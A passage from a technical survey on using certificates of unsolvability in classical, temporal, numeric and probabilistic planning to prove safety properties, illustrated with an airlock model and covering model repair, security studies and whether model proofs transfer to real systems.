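| Unreachable condition | No sequence of modelled actions makes it true. | Make the condition the only goal and certify that the task is unsolvable. |

In the solvable variant of the airlock, the inner door starts open and the intended goal is out-open. No certificate is needed to show that the plan close-inner, open-outer is safe, because none of the three states it passes through has both doors open.

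Proving a goal safe takes more work, because a plan might make the forbidden condition true and then false again before it ends. The modeller adds a variable "seen" and an action "record". The action's preconditions are the facts of the forbidden condition, here in-open and out-open, and its only effect is to make "seen" true. The new goal is {out-open, seen}. If a plan for the original goal passes through a forbidden state, inserting "record" at that point gives a plan for the new task. Deleting "record" from any plan for the new task leaves a plan for the original goal that passes through a forbidden state. The new task is therefore unsolvable exactly when the goal is safe.

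In the proof system for unsolvability, a goal is safe if every forbidden state is dead. A proof about the original task could include this as a derived statement. But the checker Helve only reports whether the whole task is unsolvable, so a user who wants Helve to verify that a goal is safe needs the recording action.

If the forbidden condition is unreachable, every goal is safe, as long as the initial state and the actions stay the same. If a goal is safe, every plan for it is safe. Neither implication holds in reverse. One plan may avoid the forbidden condition while another plan for the same goal reaches it, and the actions may permit a violation that no plan for the goal contains.

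### Forbidden states that are also dead ends

A small change to the airlock variant shows the difference between a safe goal and an unreachable condition. Suppose all four door actions require a new variable, "power", which is true at the start. An emergency override also requires power, along with in-open and out-closed, and it opens the outer door and cuts the power. The intended goal is {in-closed, out-open}.

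The plan close-inner, open-outer still reaches the goal. If the crew uses the override instead, both doors are open and no action is applicable, so the goal can't be reached. No complete plan contains the override, so the goal is safe and a checker would rightly accept a certificate for the task with the recording action. But the override is applicable in the initial state, so the crew can reach the forbidden condition in one action.

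Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, argue that verification should ignore violations of this kind. In one of their examples, set in a cave-diving domain, a diver who enters the water with one oxygen tank and swims to the first underwater location has no oxygen left to return. The model permits these steps, but the goal is to photograph that location and get the diver back to the surface, so no plan that achieves the goal begins this way. Shrinah and Eder call such a sequence an invalid counterexample. They warn that designers who try to remove it may restrict the model unnecessarily and block behaviour the system needs.

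Their method first checks that the goal is achievable. It then uses a model checker to search for a sequence that both violates the safety property and reaches the goal, and blocks all actions once the goal holds. Without the block, the model checker could return a sequence that reaches the goal and then violates the property. They also exclude plans with superfluous steps, because a detour could otherwise violate any property that the actions can violate. Their guarantee therefore covers only planners that never return such plans.

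The argument is sound if the planner completes its plan before the system acts and the system then carries out the whole plan. It fails if the system chooses one action at a time, abandons a plan halfway for a new goal, or lets a person trigger actions directly. In those cases, the condition has to be unreachable in the model.

A recent definition of a secure task for AI agents raises the same issue. *Conflux* (2026) concerns privilege escalation, in which an agent performs an action it has no authority to perform. It defines a task as secure if no execution that completes the task contains such an action. Read literally, this allows a task to count as secure even if an agent can escalate privileges and then fail to complete it.

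### Several conditions and rules about order

A STRIPS goal is a set of facts that must all be true, so a task can directly express only one forbidden combination. To cover several, the modeller adds a variable "violation" and one action per combination. Each action requires its combination's facts and makes "violation" true. The goal is {violation}, and the task is unsolvable exactly when none of the combinations is reachable. If thirty airlocks each have one forbidden combination, the task needs thirty extra actions, which a single PDDL schema with the airlock as its parameter can generate.

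Jayaraman and colleagues give an example from access control, where an organisation may want no reachable state to authorise a user for a second sensitive role if that user already belongs to one. One schema with parameters for the user and two different roles covers every case.

A single task that covers several forbidden conditions has a certificate only if all of them are unreachable. If each condition has its own task, the unreachable ones can still be proved unreachable even when another is reachable. Inductive certificates from the separate tasks can also be combined later, because their intersection is also inductive, contains the initial state, and excludes all the forbidden states.

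Rules about order need a variable that remembers the past. Take the rule "never open the outer door before checking the suits". The modeller adds

- a variable "unchecked", which is true initially, and a variable "checked", which is not;
- an action "check-suits", which adds "checked" and deletes "unchecked";
- a copy of open-outer that also requires "unchecked" and adds "too-early".

The goal is {too-early}. In the original airlock, the copy is immediately applicable, so a one-action plan breaks the rule. The modeller can fix this by making "checked" a precondition of open-outer, and therefore also of its copy. The copy then requires both "checked" and "unchecked", which are never true together. A certificate needs only two conditions, that "too-early" is false and that "checked" and "unchecked" are not both true. If the crew must check the suits before every opening, close-outer must also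 delete "checked" and add "unchecked".

### "Always" constraints and invariants

PDDL3, the version of PDDL for the 2006 planning competition, can state such rules directly. The constraint "always φ" requires φ to hold in every state a plan passes through, and "sometime φ" requires it to hold in at least one. "Sometime-before" expresses rules about order.

An "always" constraint restricts which plans the planner may return, but not which actions the model permits. Even if the airlock had no interlock, the planner could satisfy "always not both doors open" with the plan close-inner, open-outer. This plan shows that the goal can be reached safely, but other plans may be unsafe. To prove that every plan reaching the goal is safe, the modeller instead uses a "sometime" constraint to require the forbidden condition and shows that the task is unsolvable. Shrinah and Eder do this by giving the planner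 the negation of the safety property together with the intended goal. The certificates in earlier sections apply to tasks without such constraints, so a program must first translate the constraint into extra variables and actions. If the translation is wrong, the certificate could be valid but prove something other than the intended safety property.

In model checking, an invariant usually means a property that holds in every reachable state. "The doors are not both open" is an invariant of the airlock in this sense, even though the set of states it describes is not inductive. *Specification and Analysis of Dynamic Authorisation Policies* (Becker 2009) uses a stricter definition, which requires every action to preserve the property from any state where it holds. The airlock's three conditions together are an invariant in both senses. A certificate of unsolvability proves the property the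 modeller cares about by supplying a stronger one that is easier to check.

### What reachability cannot express

Reachability suits rules that a finite sequence of actions can break. No finite sequence can break the rule "whoever opens a door eventually closes it", because someone may still close the door later. But in a task with finitely many states, an endless sequence must repeat a state, so a modeller can look for a loop in which the door stays open. Extra variables store a copy of one state, and the goal is to return to that state with the door open throughout. This roughly doubles the number of variables.

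The requirement "From every reachable state, the crew can still close both doors" holds only if there is a plan from each of those states. A counterexample would be a reachable state from which no such plan exists, and a single sequence of actions can't show that no plan exists. Privacy rules such as anonymity often depend on whether an observer could tell two runs of a system apart, and neither run has to contain a forbidden state.

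### Reusing a certificate

An inductive certificate proves that the forbidden condition is unreachable from every state in its set, not just from the initial state. As long as the current state is in the set, the system can drop its plan and adopt any new goal without a new proof. This holds even if the planner for the new goal is faulty, provided the system carries out only actions whose preconditions hold.

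Suppose a sensor in the airlock fails and the model's state becomes {in-closed}, in which the outer door is neither open nor closed. No sequence of modelled actions leads to this state, but it satisfies the three conditions of the airlock invariant, so the certificate still applies. A certificate that listed only the three reachable states would not cover it. A larger set of states can therefore be more useful even when a smaller one is just as easy to check.

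A state can be proved dead even if the forbidden condition is reachable from it. In the staged proof for the airlock, {in-closed, out-closed, out-open} counts as dead only because it can't be reached from the initial state, although open-inner leads from it directly to the forbidden condition. A system in this state therefore can't rely on the proof.

If the model changes, a user can often keep the set and repeat only some of the tests:

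| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Different intended goal | nothing |
| Different initial state | that the set contains it |
| Different forbidden condition | that no state in the set satisfies it |
| New or changed action | that this action does not lead out of the set |

Suppose someone removes out-closed from the preconditions of open-inner. Of the twelve small tests that showed that the airlock invariant is inductive, only the three for open-inner have to run again. Two still pass, but the test for "the doors are not both open" fails, because the changed action leads from {in-closed, out-open} to {in-open, out-open}. The failure alone does not prove that the forbidden condition is reachable, since the invariant may also hold in states that never occur. In this case, the two-step plan open-outer, open-inner does reach the forbidden condition.

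*Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding preconditions, removing add effects or adding delete effects creates no new plans, so these changes can never create a violation. Any plan for the changed task also works in the original one, where at least the same facts are true after each step. An unsolvable task therefore stays unsolvable, though its old certificate may fail. For example, if close-inner no longer adds in-closed, it leads to the state {out-closed}, which is not on the list of three reachable states. The airlock invariant still holds after this change because it only requires certain facts not to be true together.

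### Empty proofs

A proof can be valid but uninformative. Suppose the modeller forgets in-closed in the initial state of the airlock, leaving {out-closed}. Both opening actions require in-closed, and both closing actions require an open door, so no action is applicable, which is the only reason the forbidden condition is unreachable.

This hides other errors. If open-inner also lacks its precondition out-closed, the interlock is broken, but the planner can still produce a certificate that contains only the initial state. Any correct checker would accept it, because the task really is unsolvable.

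A simple guard is to ask the planner for things that should be possible. From the correct initial state, it should find plans that open and close each door:

- open-inner;
- open-outer;
- open-inner, close-inner;
- open-outer, close-outer.

With in-closed missing, all four requests fail. More generally, the modeller can ask for a plan that uses each action at least once. An ordinary plan validator can check the results. Such plans show that the modelled actions can occur, but not that the model includes every action that matters.

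The tool verifinsta, built by Grundke and colleagues (2026), can also check the initial state directly. It turns a formal description of a domain's legal initial states into a planning task that the empty plan solves exactly when the given initial state is legal. For the airlock, the description could require each door to be open or closed, but not both. The state {out-closed} violates this requirement.

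The risk of empty proofs grows when a program changes the model until the proof succeeds. The methods of Pozanco and colleagues search for a small number of changes that make the forbidden condition unreachable. Their example is an approval workflow in which no application should be both escalated and approved. If the documents have been submitted and there are concerns about the client, the plan "submit application, escalation, direct approval" reaches this forbidden condition. One repair they mention requires a safe client for direct approval. Another removes the fact "escalated" from the effects of the escalation action. The second repair makes the task unsolvable because the model no longer records the escalation, but if the real workflow stays the same, staff can still escalate an application and then approve it.

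Their fastest method picks one fact in the forbidden condition and deletes it from the effects of every action that could make it true. It succeeded on all 90 test tasks, while the next best method succeeded on 49. In the airlock example, it could delete in-open from the effects of open-inner, so that the inner door never opens in the model. Other methods disabled actions by adding impossible preconditions, such as requiring a block to stand on itself. Pozanco and colleagues suggest preventing this by restricting the allowed changes. Their definition of a repair does not require ordinary goals to stay reachable, so testing those goals afterwards is essential.

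### Harm counted as cost

A forbidden condition is either reachable or not, but harm often comes in degrees. A modeller can set the cost of each action to the harm it causes. A lower-bound certificate then proves that every plan for the goal causes at least B units of harm. If the planner has found a plan that causes exactly B units, the certificate shows that no plan is less harmful. If B is more than the operator will accept, the goal isn't worth pursuing with the available actions.

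Such a certificate proves only a minimum. Suppose each opening of the outer door vents one unit of air, and no other action vents any. Every plan for the solvable variant then vents at least one unit, but a plan may open and close the outer door a thousand times before reaching the goal. To prove that no sequence of actions vents more than ten units, the modeller has to add a counter to the state and make "eleven units vented" the forbidden condition. In the airlock as modelled, that condition would be reachable, since nothing limits the number of openings.

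Action costs can also count the faults needed to reach a forbidden condition. The forbidden condition is the goal, each fault costs 1, and ordinary actions cost 0. A lower bound of B on plan cost then proves that fewer than B faults can never lead to the forbidden condition.

For example, suppose both doors start closed and a sensor fault can make out-closed true while the outer door is open. The sequence open-outer, fault, open-inner then opens both doors at cost 1. If open-inner instead requires "closed" readings from two sensors, each with its own fault, the minimum cost rises to 2. A certificate for B = 2 proves that one sensor fault is not enough to open both doors. The certificate covers only the faults in the model, so a single event that disables both sensors would need its own action.

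*CloudLens* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2024) uses costs in a related way to search for attacks on cloud systems. Every action costs 1, and the planner looks for the attack with the lowest total cost. A lower bound on that cost would therefore limit how short an attack can be, not how much damage it does. Most of the attacks it found took two or three actions, counting the one that selects which user the attacker controls.

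### Published uses in security

Security researchers have used planners mostly to find violations rather than to prove that none exist. In penetration testing, a system counts as safe if no intrusion plan exists, as Bäckström and colleagues explain, but a tester learns most from a plan that succeeds.

Kazdagli and colleagues applied the planner Fast Downward to the access rules of 14 commercial organisations that use Amazon's cloud services. They modelled six types of attack, including deleting resources, stealing sensitive data and encrypting data for ransom. The planner found 507 users without administrator rights whose accounts an attacker could exploit in at least one of these attacks.

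A failed search would be weaker evidence. On a public benchmark of 31 known attacks, Kazdagli and colleagues' tool found the 19 that their model could express. It missed the other 12 because the researchers had left the relevant services out of the model to keep the tasks small. An "unsolvable" verdict for any of those 12 would have been correct for the model, even though the real system was open to attack. Large configurations also exhausted the planner's memory, so the researchers split them by account. A proof of unsolvability for one account would not rule out an attack that passes through several.

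Becker tried to prove that an unauthorized state is unreachable. He translated into PDDL policies that define who may do what and how each action changes later permissions. For a policy governing students' marks, he asked whether a lecturer could appoint two students as demonstrators for each other, which would let them set each other's marks. The correct answer is no, but the planner FF failed to prove this in reasonable time, even with only ten people and other objects in the task. FF typically took about 120 milliseconds to find violations in the other policies.

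A theorem prover took about 1.1 seconds, including the time to generate the formula, to prove that every action preserves the rule against mutual appointments. As with the airlock, the rule alone was not enough, and Becker had to add that two students cannot each be in a higher year than the other.

The theorem prover's result holds for any number of students, while a planner's proof would cover only one initial state and one finite list of people. An additional person could make a violation possible. But someone has to find a suitable invariant for the theorem prover, which Becker says is often difficult. Planners that produce certificates can help, because they construct the invariant themselves. FF dates from 2001, long before researchers began to develop planners for unsolvable tasks, so its failure is weak evidence about current ones.

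None of these security studies used an independent program to check a certificate of unsolvability. Pozanco and colleagues, who cite such certificates, confirmed their repairs by rerunning the planner SymK, which found no plan. Checking a certificate could replace that second run and remove the need to trust SymK, but the workflow that no longer records escalations would also pass this check.

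## Simultaneous actions, time, numbers and chance

The certificates described so far are for tasks in which actions happen one at a time, each action has one certain outcome, and there are finitely many true-or-false variables and a fixed set of objects. Many real systems don't meet all of these conditions.

The airlock shows what can go wrong when actions overlap. In the classical model, an opening action checks its preconditions and takes effect in a single step. Suppose instead that each door takes five seconds to open and that its control checks only at the start that both doors are closed. If two people press the two buttons at the same moment, both checks succeed, and five seconds later both doors are open. The certificate is still valid for the classical model, where this can't happen, but it doesn't cover the airlock with slow doors.

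### Actions that overlap

In temporal planning, actions have durations and can overlap. An action can have conditions and effects at its start and end, and conditions that must hold throughout. Bernardini, Fagnani and Smith (2017), in *Extracting Lifted Mutual Exclusion Invariants from Temporal Planning Domains*, describe the "no moving targets" rule, which forbids interfering events from happening at the same instant. Two events interfere if one changes a variable that the other requires, or if one adds a variable that the other deletes.

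Whether both doors can open depends on how the modeller describes an opening:

| Model of an opening that takes five seconds | Both start together | Second starts two seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| Both doors must be closed at the start; all effects come at the end | both doors open | both doors open |
| As above, but the other door must also stay closed throughout | both doors open | not a valid plan |
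| As in the first row, but the moving door stops counting as closed at the start | the rule forbids it | not a valid plan |

The two starts in the first row change nothing, so they don't interfere. The condition in the second row blocks the later opening because the inner door is already open when the outer one finishes opening. But if both finish together, each door counts as closed until that instant, so neither action violates its condition.

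In the third row the forbidden condition is unreachable, but the rule excludes a simultaneous start by definition, so this result doesn't show that such a start is harmless. If the controls don't enforce an order between the two buttons, the modeller has to add an action that opens both doors at once, and the task then has a one-step plan.

Bernardini and colleagues prove that executing non-interfering events one after another, in any order, leads to the same state as executing them together. A classical certificate therefore also covers simultaneous actions that do not interfere, such as opening doors in two different airlocks.

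This gives a simple way to certify with classical tools that some temporal tasks are unsolvable. The modeller splits each action into a "start" action and a "finish" action, with a variable that is true in between, and ignores timing. Every temporal plan then corresponds to a classical plan for the split task, so if the split task is unsolvable, so is the temporal one. In the table's third task, each door can be closed, opening or open. A certificate needs only ten pairs of variables that are never true together: three for each door, because it is in only one state at a time, and four across the doors, because one must be closed while the other is opening or open.

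The method fails when the task is unsolvable only because time runs out. In a benchmark called MatchCellar, someone with one free hand has to mend three fuses by the light of a single match. The match burns for five seconds and each fuse takes two, so there isn't time to mend all three, though the task would be easy without the time limit.

### Certificates for temporal planning

Wang and Abdulaziz presented a system that certifies such tasks in October 2025, and a later revision added numeric variables. It works in four steps:

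1. An unverified grounder turns the PDDL files into a finite task.
2. A verified program encodes the task as a network of timed automata.
3. TChecker, an unverified model checker, looks for a way to reach the goal in the network. If there is none, it outputs a certificate.
4. A verified checker by Wimmer and von Mutius tests the certificate against the network.

A timed automaton is a graph of locations connected by transitions, with clocks that all run at the same speed. A transition can require a clock to have reached a certain value and can reset clocks to zero. In a network, several automata run side by side and share variables.

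The encoding uses one automaton per action, with locations for "inactive", "starting", "running" and "ending". No time can pass in "starting" or "ending", so all the changes at one instant happen together. Each action has two clocks, which measure the time since it last started and last ended. The automaton uses the first to check the duration and both to enforce the rule against interference. In the third row of the table, for example, the outer door can start to open only if the clock measuring the time since the inner door last started to open is above zero.

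Each variable of the task also has a lock counter, which records how many running actions need it to stay true. No action may make a variable false while its counter is above zero. A separate main automaton sets up the initial state and can move to its goal location only when the goal holds and no action is running.

Clocks can take infinitely many values, so TChecker groups these values into zones, which are sets described by inequalities. The explored zones serve as the certificate. They act as an inductive set, because neither a transition nor the passage of time leads out of them, and they do not contain the goal location.

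The certificate concerns the network, so the encoding must preserve every plan. Wang and Abdulaziz proved in Isabelle that if the task has a valid plan, the network has a run that reaches the goal location. If no such run exists, the task is unsolvable. The proof builds the run by going through the plan's time points in order. At each time point, actions that are ending release their locks, then all effects take place, and then actions that are starting set their locks. This order is also why two doors that finish together in the second row of the table can both open.

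The network may contain runs that match no valid plan, because the encoding checks numeric conditions on a running action only at its start and end. Such a run can prevent the system from certifying an unsolvable task, but it can't lead to a false certificate.

The whole formalization has about 43,200 lines. People wrote just over half of them, and language models wrote almost all of the numeric extension. Users still have to trust the grounder and the PDDL parser, as with classical certificates.

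### What the temporal certificates cover

The system accepts tasks in which conditions on true-or-false variables are lists of facts that must hold and effects occur only at the start or end of an action. Action durations must lie between fixed bounds. Numeric variables must take whole-number values, and the system must be able to compute a finite range for each.

No action may overlap with itself, so a certificate does not cover a second person starting an action while the first is still carrying it out, unless the model has a separate action for each person. Gigante and colleagues showed that without this condition, temporal planning is undecidable if interfering events may follow each other arbitrarily closely, so no program can give the right answer for every task. With it, temporal planning is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning.

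The fragment also excludes continuous change, such as air pressure that falls while a valve is open. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that when a planner for hybrid systems finds no plan, the user can't tell whether the task is unsolvable or the planner ran into undecidability.

Wang and Abdulaziz compared their system with unverified tools on 397 tasks from five domains, with 30 minutes and 48 GiB of memory per run:

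| Tool | Tasks proved unsolvable |
|---|---|
| nuXmv (model checker) | 146 |
| TAMER (planner), better of two variants | 112 |
| OPTIC (planner) | 106 |
| Wang and Abdulaziz's system | 75 |
| UPPAAL (model checker) | 66 |

Of the 75 certified tasks, 68 come from one domain, in which robots with limited batteries carry pallets. In a version of that domain with fuller batteries, the system certified none of 128 tasks. In the other three domains it certified 7 of 29.

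TChecker and the certificate checker take nearly all of the running time because both have to go through the explored states, while the encoding takes almost none. A more aggressive way of merging zones reduced one MatchCellar certificate from 835 MB to 242 MB, but the verified checker does not yet support it. nuXmv did best because it looks for an inductive invariant instead of exploring states one by one, which suggests that a verified checker for such invariants could cover more tasks.

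### Uncertain effects

If an action can have several outcomes and nobody controls which one occurs, the modeller can replace it with one ordinary action per outcome, each with the original preconditions. If the resulting classical task is unsolvable, no execution of the original system reaches the forbidden condition.

Any execution that reaches the goal can be turned into a plan for the classical task, so that task is solvable. At each step of the execution, some action was applicable and one of its outcomes occurred. The ordinary action for that outcome has the same preconditions and leads to the same next state, so it can replace the original step. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent chose its actions or what it could observe, so the unsolvability proof also holds for an agent that can't see the whole state.

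In the airlock, closing the outer door might fail and leave everything unchanged. The extra action for this outcome has no effects, so the old certificate remains valid. In a worse failure, the door jams open while its sensor reports it closed. The extra action then adds out-closed without deleting out-open. This breaks one of the three conditions of the airlock invariant and lets the inner door open too, as in the earlier sensor-fault example.

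The classical task has a plan exactly when some combination of outcomes, however unlikely, leads to the forbidden condition. A jam that can lead to that condition therefore rules out a certificate of unsolvability, even if it happens only once in a million closings.

The method can also allow combinations that can't occur. Suppose a faulty batch of sensors affects either the inner door or the outer door, but nobody knows which. If each closing action has a "sensor fails" outcome, the model allows both sensors to fail. A more accurate model records the faulty door in the initial state. This gives two possible initial states, and one inductive set containing both covers either case.

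### Bounds on risk

If the outcomes have known probabilities, the useful claim may be that the risk of reaching the forbidden condition is at most some number p, whichever actions the agent chooses. A closed set of states is not enough to prove this. The certificate can instead assign a number f(s) between 0 and 1 to every state s, such that

- f(s) = 1 if the forbidden condition holds in s;
- for every action applicable in s, f(s) is at least the average of f over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

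The risk from the initial state I is then at most f(I). The proof is by induction on the number of steps. With no steps left, the risk from a state s is 1 if s is forbidden and 0 otherwise, so it is at most f(s). If f bounds the risk for n steps, then by the second condition it also bounds the risk for n + 1 steps. An inductive certificate is the special case in which f is 0 inside the set and 1 outside it.

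Suppose the outer door jams with its sensor reading "closed" in one of every 1,000 closings. If the crew may open and close the door indefinitely, a jam is eventually certain, and no bound below 1 holds. If a counter limits the crew to ten closings, f can be k/1000 while the door works and k closings remain, and 1 after a jam. A closing then changes f from k/1000 to 1 with probability 1/1000, and to (k − 1)/1000 otherwise. The average value of f after a closing is therefore at most k/1000, so the total risk over ten closings is at most 10/1000, or 1%.

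The conditions on f are linear inequalities, so a linear program can find the smallest valid f when there are few enough states to list. Large tasks would need a compact description of f, much as classical certificates need compact descriptions of sets. Wang and Abdulaziz list a related verified tool by Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, which solves decision problems with probabilities and rewards and includes a certificate checker for linear programs. Using such a tool for safety would require expressing the risk as a reward.

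### Numeric variables

Numbers without upper limits make the state space infinite. Unreachability is then undecidable in general, even if actions can only add constants to variables and compare variables with constants. Gnad, Helmert and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Planning over Integers* for tasks with just two numeric variables and one variable with finitely many values.

The proof by Gnad and colleagues uses functions like the one in the Collatz conjecture, which halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1. John Conway showed in 1987 that for one function of this kind, no program can decide for every starting number whether applying the function repeatedly leads to 1. The proof turns any such function into a planning task whose goal is to reach 1.

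To apply the Collatz function to x = 7, one action repeatedly subtracts 2 from x and adds 1 to a buffer. After three applications, x is 1 and the buffer is 3. The remainder of 1 means that the number was odd, so another action adds 2 to x, which triples the remainder. A third action adds 6 to x for each unit in the buffer, which gives 21. A last action adds 1, so x ends at 22, which is 3 × 7 + 1.

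Because numeric planning is undecidable, no certificate format with a sound checker that always finishes in finite time can cover every unsolvable numeric task. If one did, a program could go through all action sequences and all possible certificates in order of length until it found a plan or a valid certificate. It would then decide every numeric task, which is impossible. In classical planning, every unsolvable task has a certificate, though it may be very long.

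Numeric planning is decidable under several restrictions. *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) shows this for tasks with only two numeric variables. Its method divides the plane of possible values into regions where the same actions are applicable, and searches over regularly spaced sequences of states rather than single states. *Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning* obtains other decidable cases by limiting how numeric variables depend on each other.

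Wang and Abdulaziz instead work out a finite range for each variable. Their program starts with the initial value and repeatedly extends the range to cover whatever the actions can produce. To make sure it finishes, it always extends a range to the next number in a fixed list taken from the task, or to infinity. If each opening of the outer door vents one unit of air and requires that fewer than ten units have been vented, the program finds the range 0 to 10. Without that precondition, the range becomes infinite and the system gives no verdict.

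An invariant can also work for unbounded numbers. If every opening adds 1 to both "vented" and "openings", then vented ≤ openings always holds, however large the two numbers get.

A fourth option is to ignore exact amounts. Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Qualitative Numerical Planning*, study tasks in which actions increase or decrease variables by unspecified amounts, and these tasks are decidable. The same idea can prove unreachability if a task's only numeric tests are whether non-negative variables are zero. The model records only whether each variable is zero or positive, so a decrease can leave a positive variable either positive or zero. Making each outcome a separate action gives a classical task, and if that task is unsolvable, so is the numeric one. This method can again miss unsolvable tasks, because the classical task allows a full tank to run empty in one step.

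### Proofs for a whole domain

A classical certificate for thirty airlocks doesn't cover a station that adds a thirty-first, even though the same argument obviously works.

One proof about the action schemas can cover any number of airlocks. Suppose each schema has an airlock a as its parameter, and the invariant is that the three conditions hold for every airlock. An action on a leaves all other airlocks unchanged, so only the conditions on a need checking, using the same twelve small tests as before. If all of them pass, the forbidden condition is unreachable in every task whose initial state satisfies the invariant.

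No method can find such domain-wide proofs for all domains. *The Universal PDDL Domain* (Haslum and Corrêa, 2024) shows that a single domain file can be used for every STRIPS task. The task's variables and actions become objects, the initial state lists each action's preconditions and effects, and one schema, "apply", executes an action. Knowing the domain file therefore does not always make a task easier. The paper also cites the criticism that PDDL does not always let a modeller specify which initial states and goals are intended, and a domain-wide proof needs this information.

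The general question is undecidable. A domain can simulate a computer whose memory cells are the objects, with "the program halts" as the forbidden condition. A program that halts uses finitely many cells, so some task in the domain has enough objects to reach the condition. The condition is therefore unreachable in all tasks exactly when the program runs forever, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it runs forever.

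Useful special cases are still easy to find. The method of Bernardini and colleagues looks for groups of facts where at most one can be true at a time, such as the possible positions of a robot. It examines the schemas without grounding them, and its checks take linear or low polynomial time in the size of the domain. It also handles actions with durations. But *Guarantees for Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning (Extended Paper)* (2019) notes that many methods find invariants by guessing candidates and testing them, and often miss some.

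Proof assistants allow much richer invariants. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write, for each of 13 domains, a program that produces a plan for any task and a Lean proof that the program always succeeds. The model completed the proof for 12 domains, in 9 to 54 minutes each. People specified which initial states and goals are valid and which invariants should hold. The model then had to prove that applying any action schema in a valid state leads to a valid state.

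A domain-wide safety proof needs these lemmas. If no valid state satisfies the forbidden condition, the condition is unreachable in every valid task of the domain. Stein and colleagues used the lemmas to prove that plans exist rather than that states are unreachable, but their results suggest that language models can already write many such proofs once someone has stated the invariant.

The same reasoning can establish dead ends for a whole domain. In Spanner, one of the 13 domains, a man walks along a one-way path, picks up spanners and uses them to tighten nuts at the end. Each spanner works only once. The argument compares the number of usable spanners he carries or can still reach with the number of loose nuts. Walking can lower the first number but never raise it, picking up a spanner changes neither number, and tightening a nut lowers both by 1. So once there are fewer usable spanners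 than loose nuts, the goal is unreachable, however many spanners, nuts and locations there are. A proof like this could close the gap that LeanPlan leaves for the states it discards in Spanner.

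## Whether a proof about the model holds in the world

A certificate of unsolvability proves that no sequence of modelled actions reaches the forbidden condition. To conclude that a real airlock is safe, its operator needs four further premises:

- The forbidden condition captures the harm.
- The initial state is true of the real airlock.
- Every real change that matters corresponds to modelled actions.
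- The crew and the control system do nothing outside the model.

A checker reads only the task and the certificate, so it can't test whether the model matches the real airlock, and someone has to compare the two.

### When the proof transfers

The premises can be made exact with a map m, which assigns a model state m(x) to every state x of the real system. For the airlock, m could make in-open true whenever the inner door has any gap at all and in-closed true whenever it is fully shut, and treat the outer door the same way. The proof transfers to the real system if the map meets three conditions:

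- Start condition: the real system starts in a state x₀ with m(x₀) = I.
- Step condition: whenever the real system changes from x to y, either m(y) = m(x) or some sequence of modelled actions leads from m(x) to m(y).
- Harm condition: if x is harmful, the forbidden condition holds in m(x).

The proof is by induction. Let x₀, x₁, …, xₙ be the states that the real system passes through. The model state m(x₀) is I, which is trivially reachable from I. By the step condition, m(xₖ₊₁) is either the same state as m(xₖ) or reachable from it by further actions, so if m(xₖ) is reachable from I, then m(xₖ₊₁) is too. Every m(xₖ) is therefore reachable from I. The certificate proves that the forbidden condition holds in no reachable state, so by the harm condition none of the real states is harmful.

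Real doors move continuously, but m has only finitely many values, so a new step can begin each time the value changes. The step condition covers both the premise about real changes and the premise about the crew and the control system.

An inductive certificate allows weaker conditions. If S is its set of states, m(x₀) only has to be in S, and no real change may lead from a state that m maps into S to one that m maps outside it. An unmodelled change is therefore harmless if it keeps the state in S. For instance, no modelled action produces the lost sensor reading in an earlier example, but losing the reading leaves the airlock's state in S.

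*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls a model a sound abstraction if its behaviour covers that of the real system in this way. The paper's definition is more general, because it lets one real state correspond to several model states and allows for probabilities. Under both definitions, the model may include actions that the real system lacks, but it must include everything the real system can do.

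### Four failures in the airlock

Each premise can fail while the certificate remains valid:

| Premise | How it can fail | Condition violated |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden condition captures the harm | a worn seal lets air escape while both doors are closed | harm |
| The initial state is true | the inner door is ajar at the start | start |
| Every real change that matters is modelled | an emergency handle opens the outer door | step |
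| Nobody acts outside the model | after a restart, the controller opens a door without checking the other one | step |

Suppose the emergency handle opens the outer door mechanically, whatever the position of the inner door. The crew opens the inner door, so the real state maps to the model state {in-open, out-closed}. Someone then pulls the handle, and the real state now maps to {in-open, out-open}. No sequence of modelled actions reaches that model state, so the step condition fails.

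Adding the handle to the model introduces a new action, pull-handle, which requires out-closed, adds out-open and deletes out-closed. The task can now be solved by open-inner followed by pull-handle, so no valid certificate of unsolvability exists. If engineers fit a bolt that blocks the handle while the inner door is open, pull-handle gains the precondition in-closed. It then has the same preconditions and effects as open-outer, and the old invariant holds again.

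Choosing a different map can't fix a false premise. Suppose the outer door is open but its sensor is stuck on "closed", so the controller opens the inner door. If the variables stand for the true positions of the doors, the controller opens the inner door while out-closed is false, which violates the step condition. If they stand for the sensor readings, the step matches open-inner, but both doors are then open while out-open is false in the model, which violates the harm condition.

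### Errors in domain models

Even a published benchmark can have a false initial state. In a Floortile training task for the 2023 planning competition, the initial state listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it, so another robot could move onto the same tile. Pereira and colleagues found the error with LeanPlan's assumption checks, and the organisers have since corrected it.

This error was less dangerous because it could cause only a false alarm that two robots can share a tile, not a false proof that they can't. In STRIPS, an extra true fact never makes an action inapplicable, so any plan for the correct task also works in the faulty one. A missing fact can cause a false proof, as in the airlock task whose initial state lacked in-closed.

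Language models now write many planning tasks and domains. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), more than 96% of the PDDL they generate is syntactically correct, but on the benchmark Planetarium only 24.8% to 34.2% has the intended meaning. Planetarium dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

Even when stronger language models write a planning task, it can be solvable without matching the description it came from. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave language models a domain file and had them write problem files from descriptions in ordinary language. The system accepted a file if it parsed, fitted the domain and had a valid plan, and if a second call to a language model found no mismatch with the description. Otherwise the model got feedback and up to two more attempts. Many more files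 passed these tests than matched the reference files. Most of the experiments used GPT-4.1 mini, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern. A mismatch with the reference is not always an error, because two different files can describe the same task.

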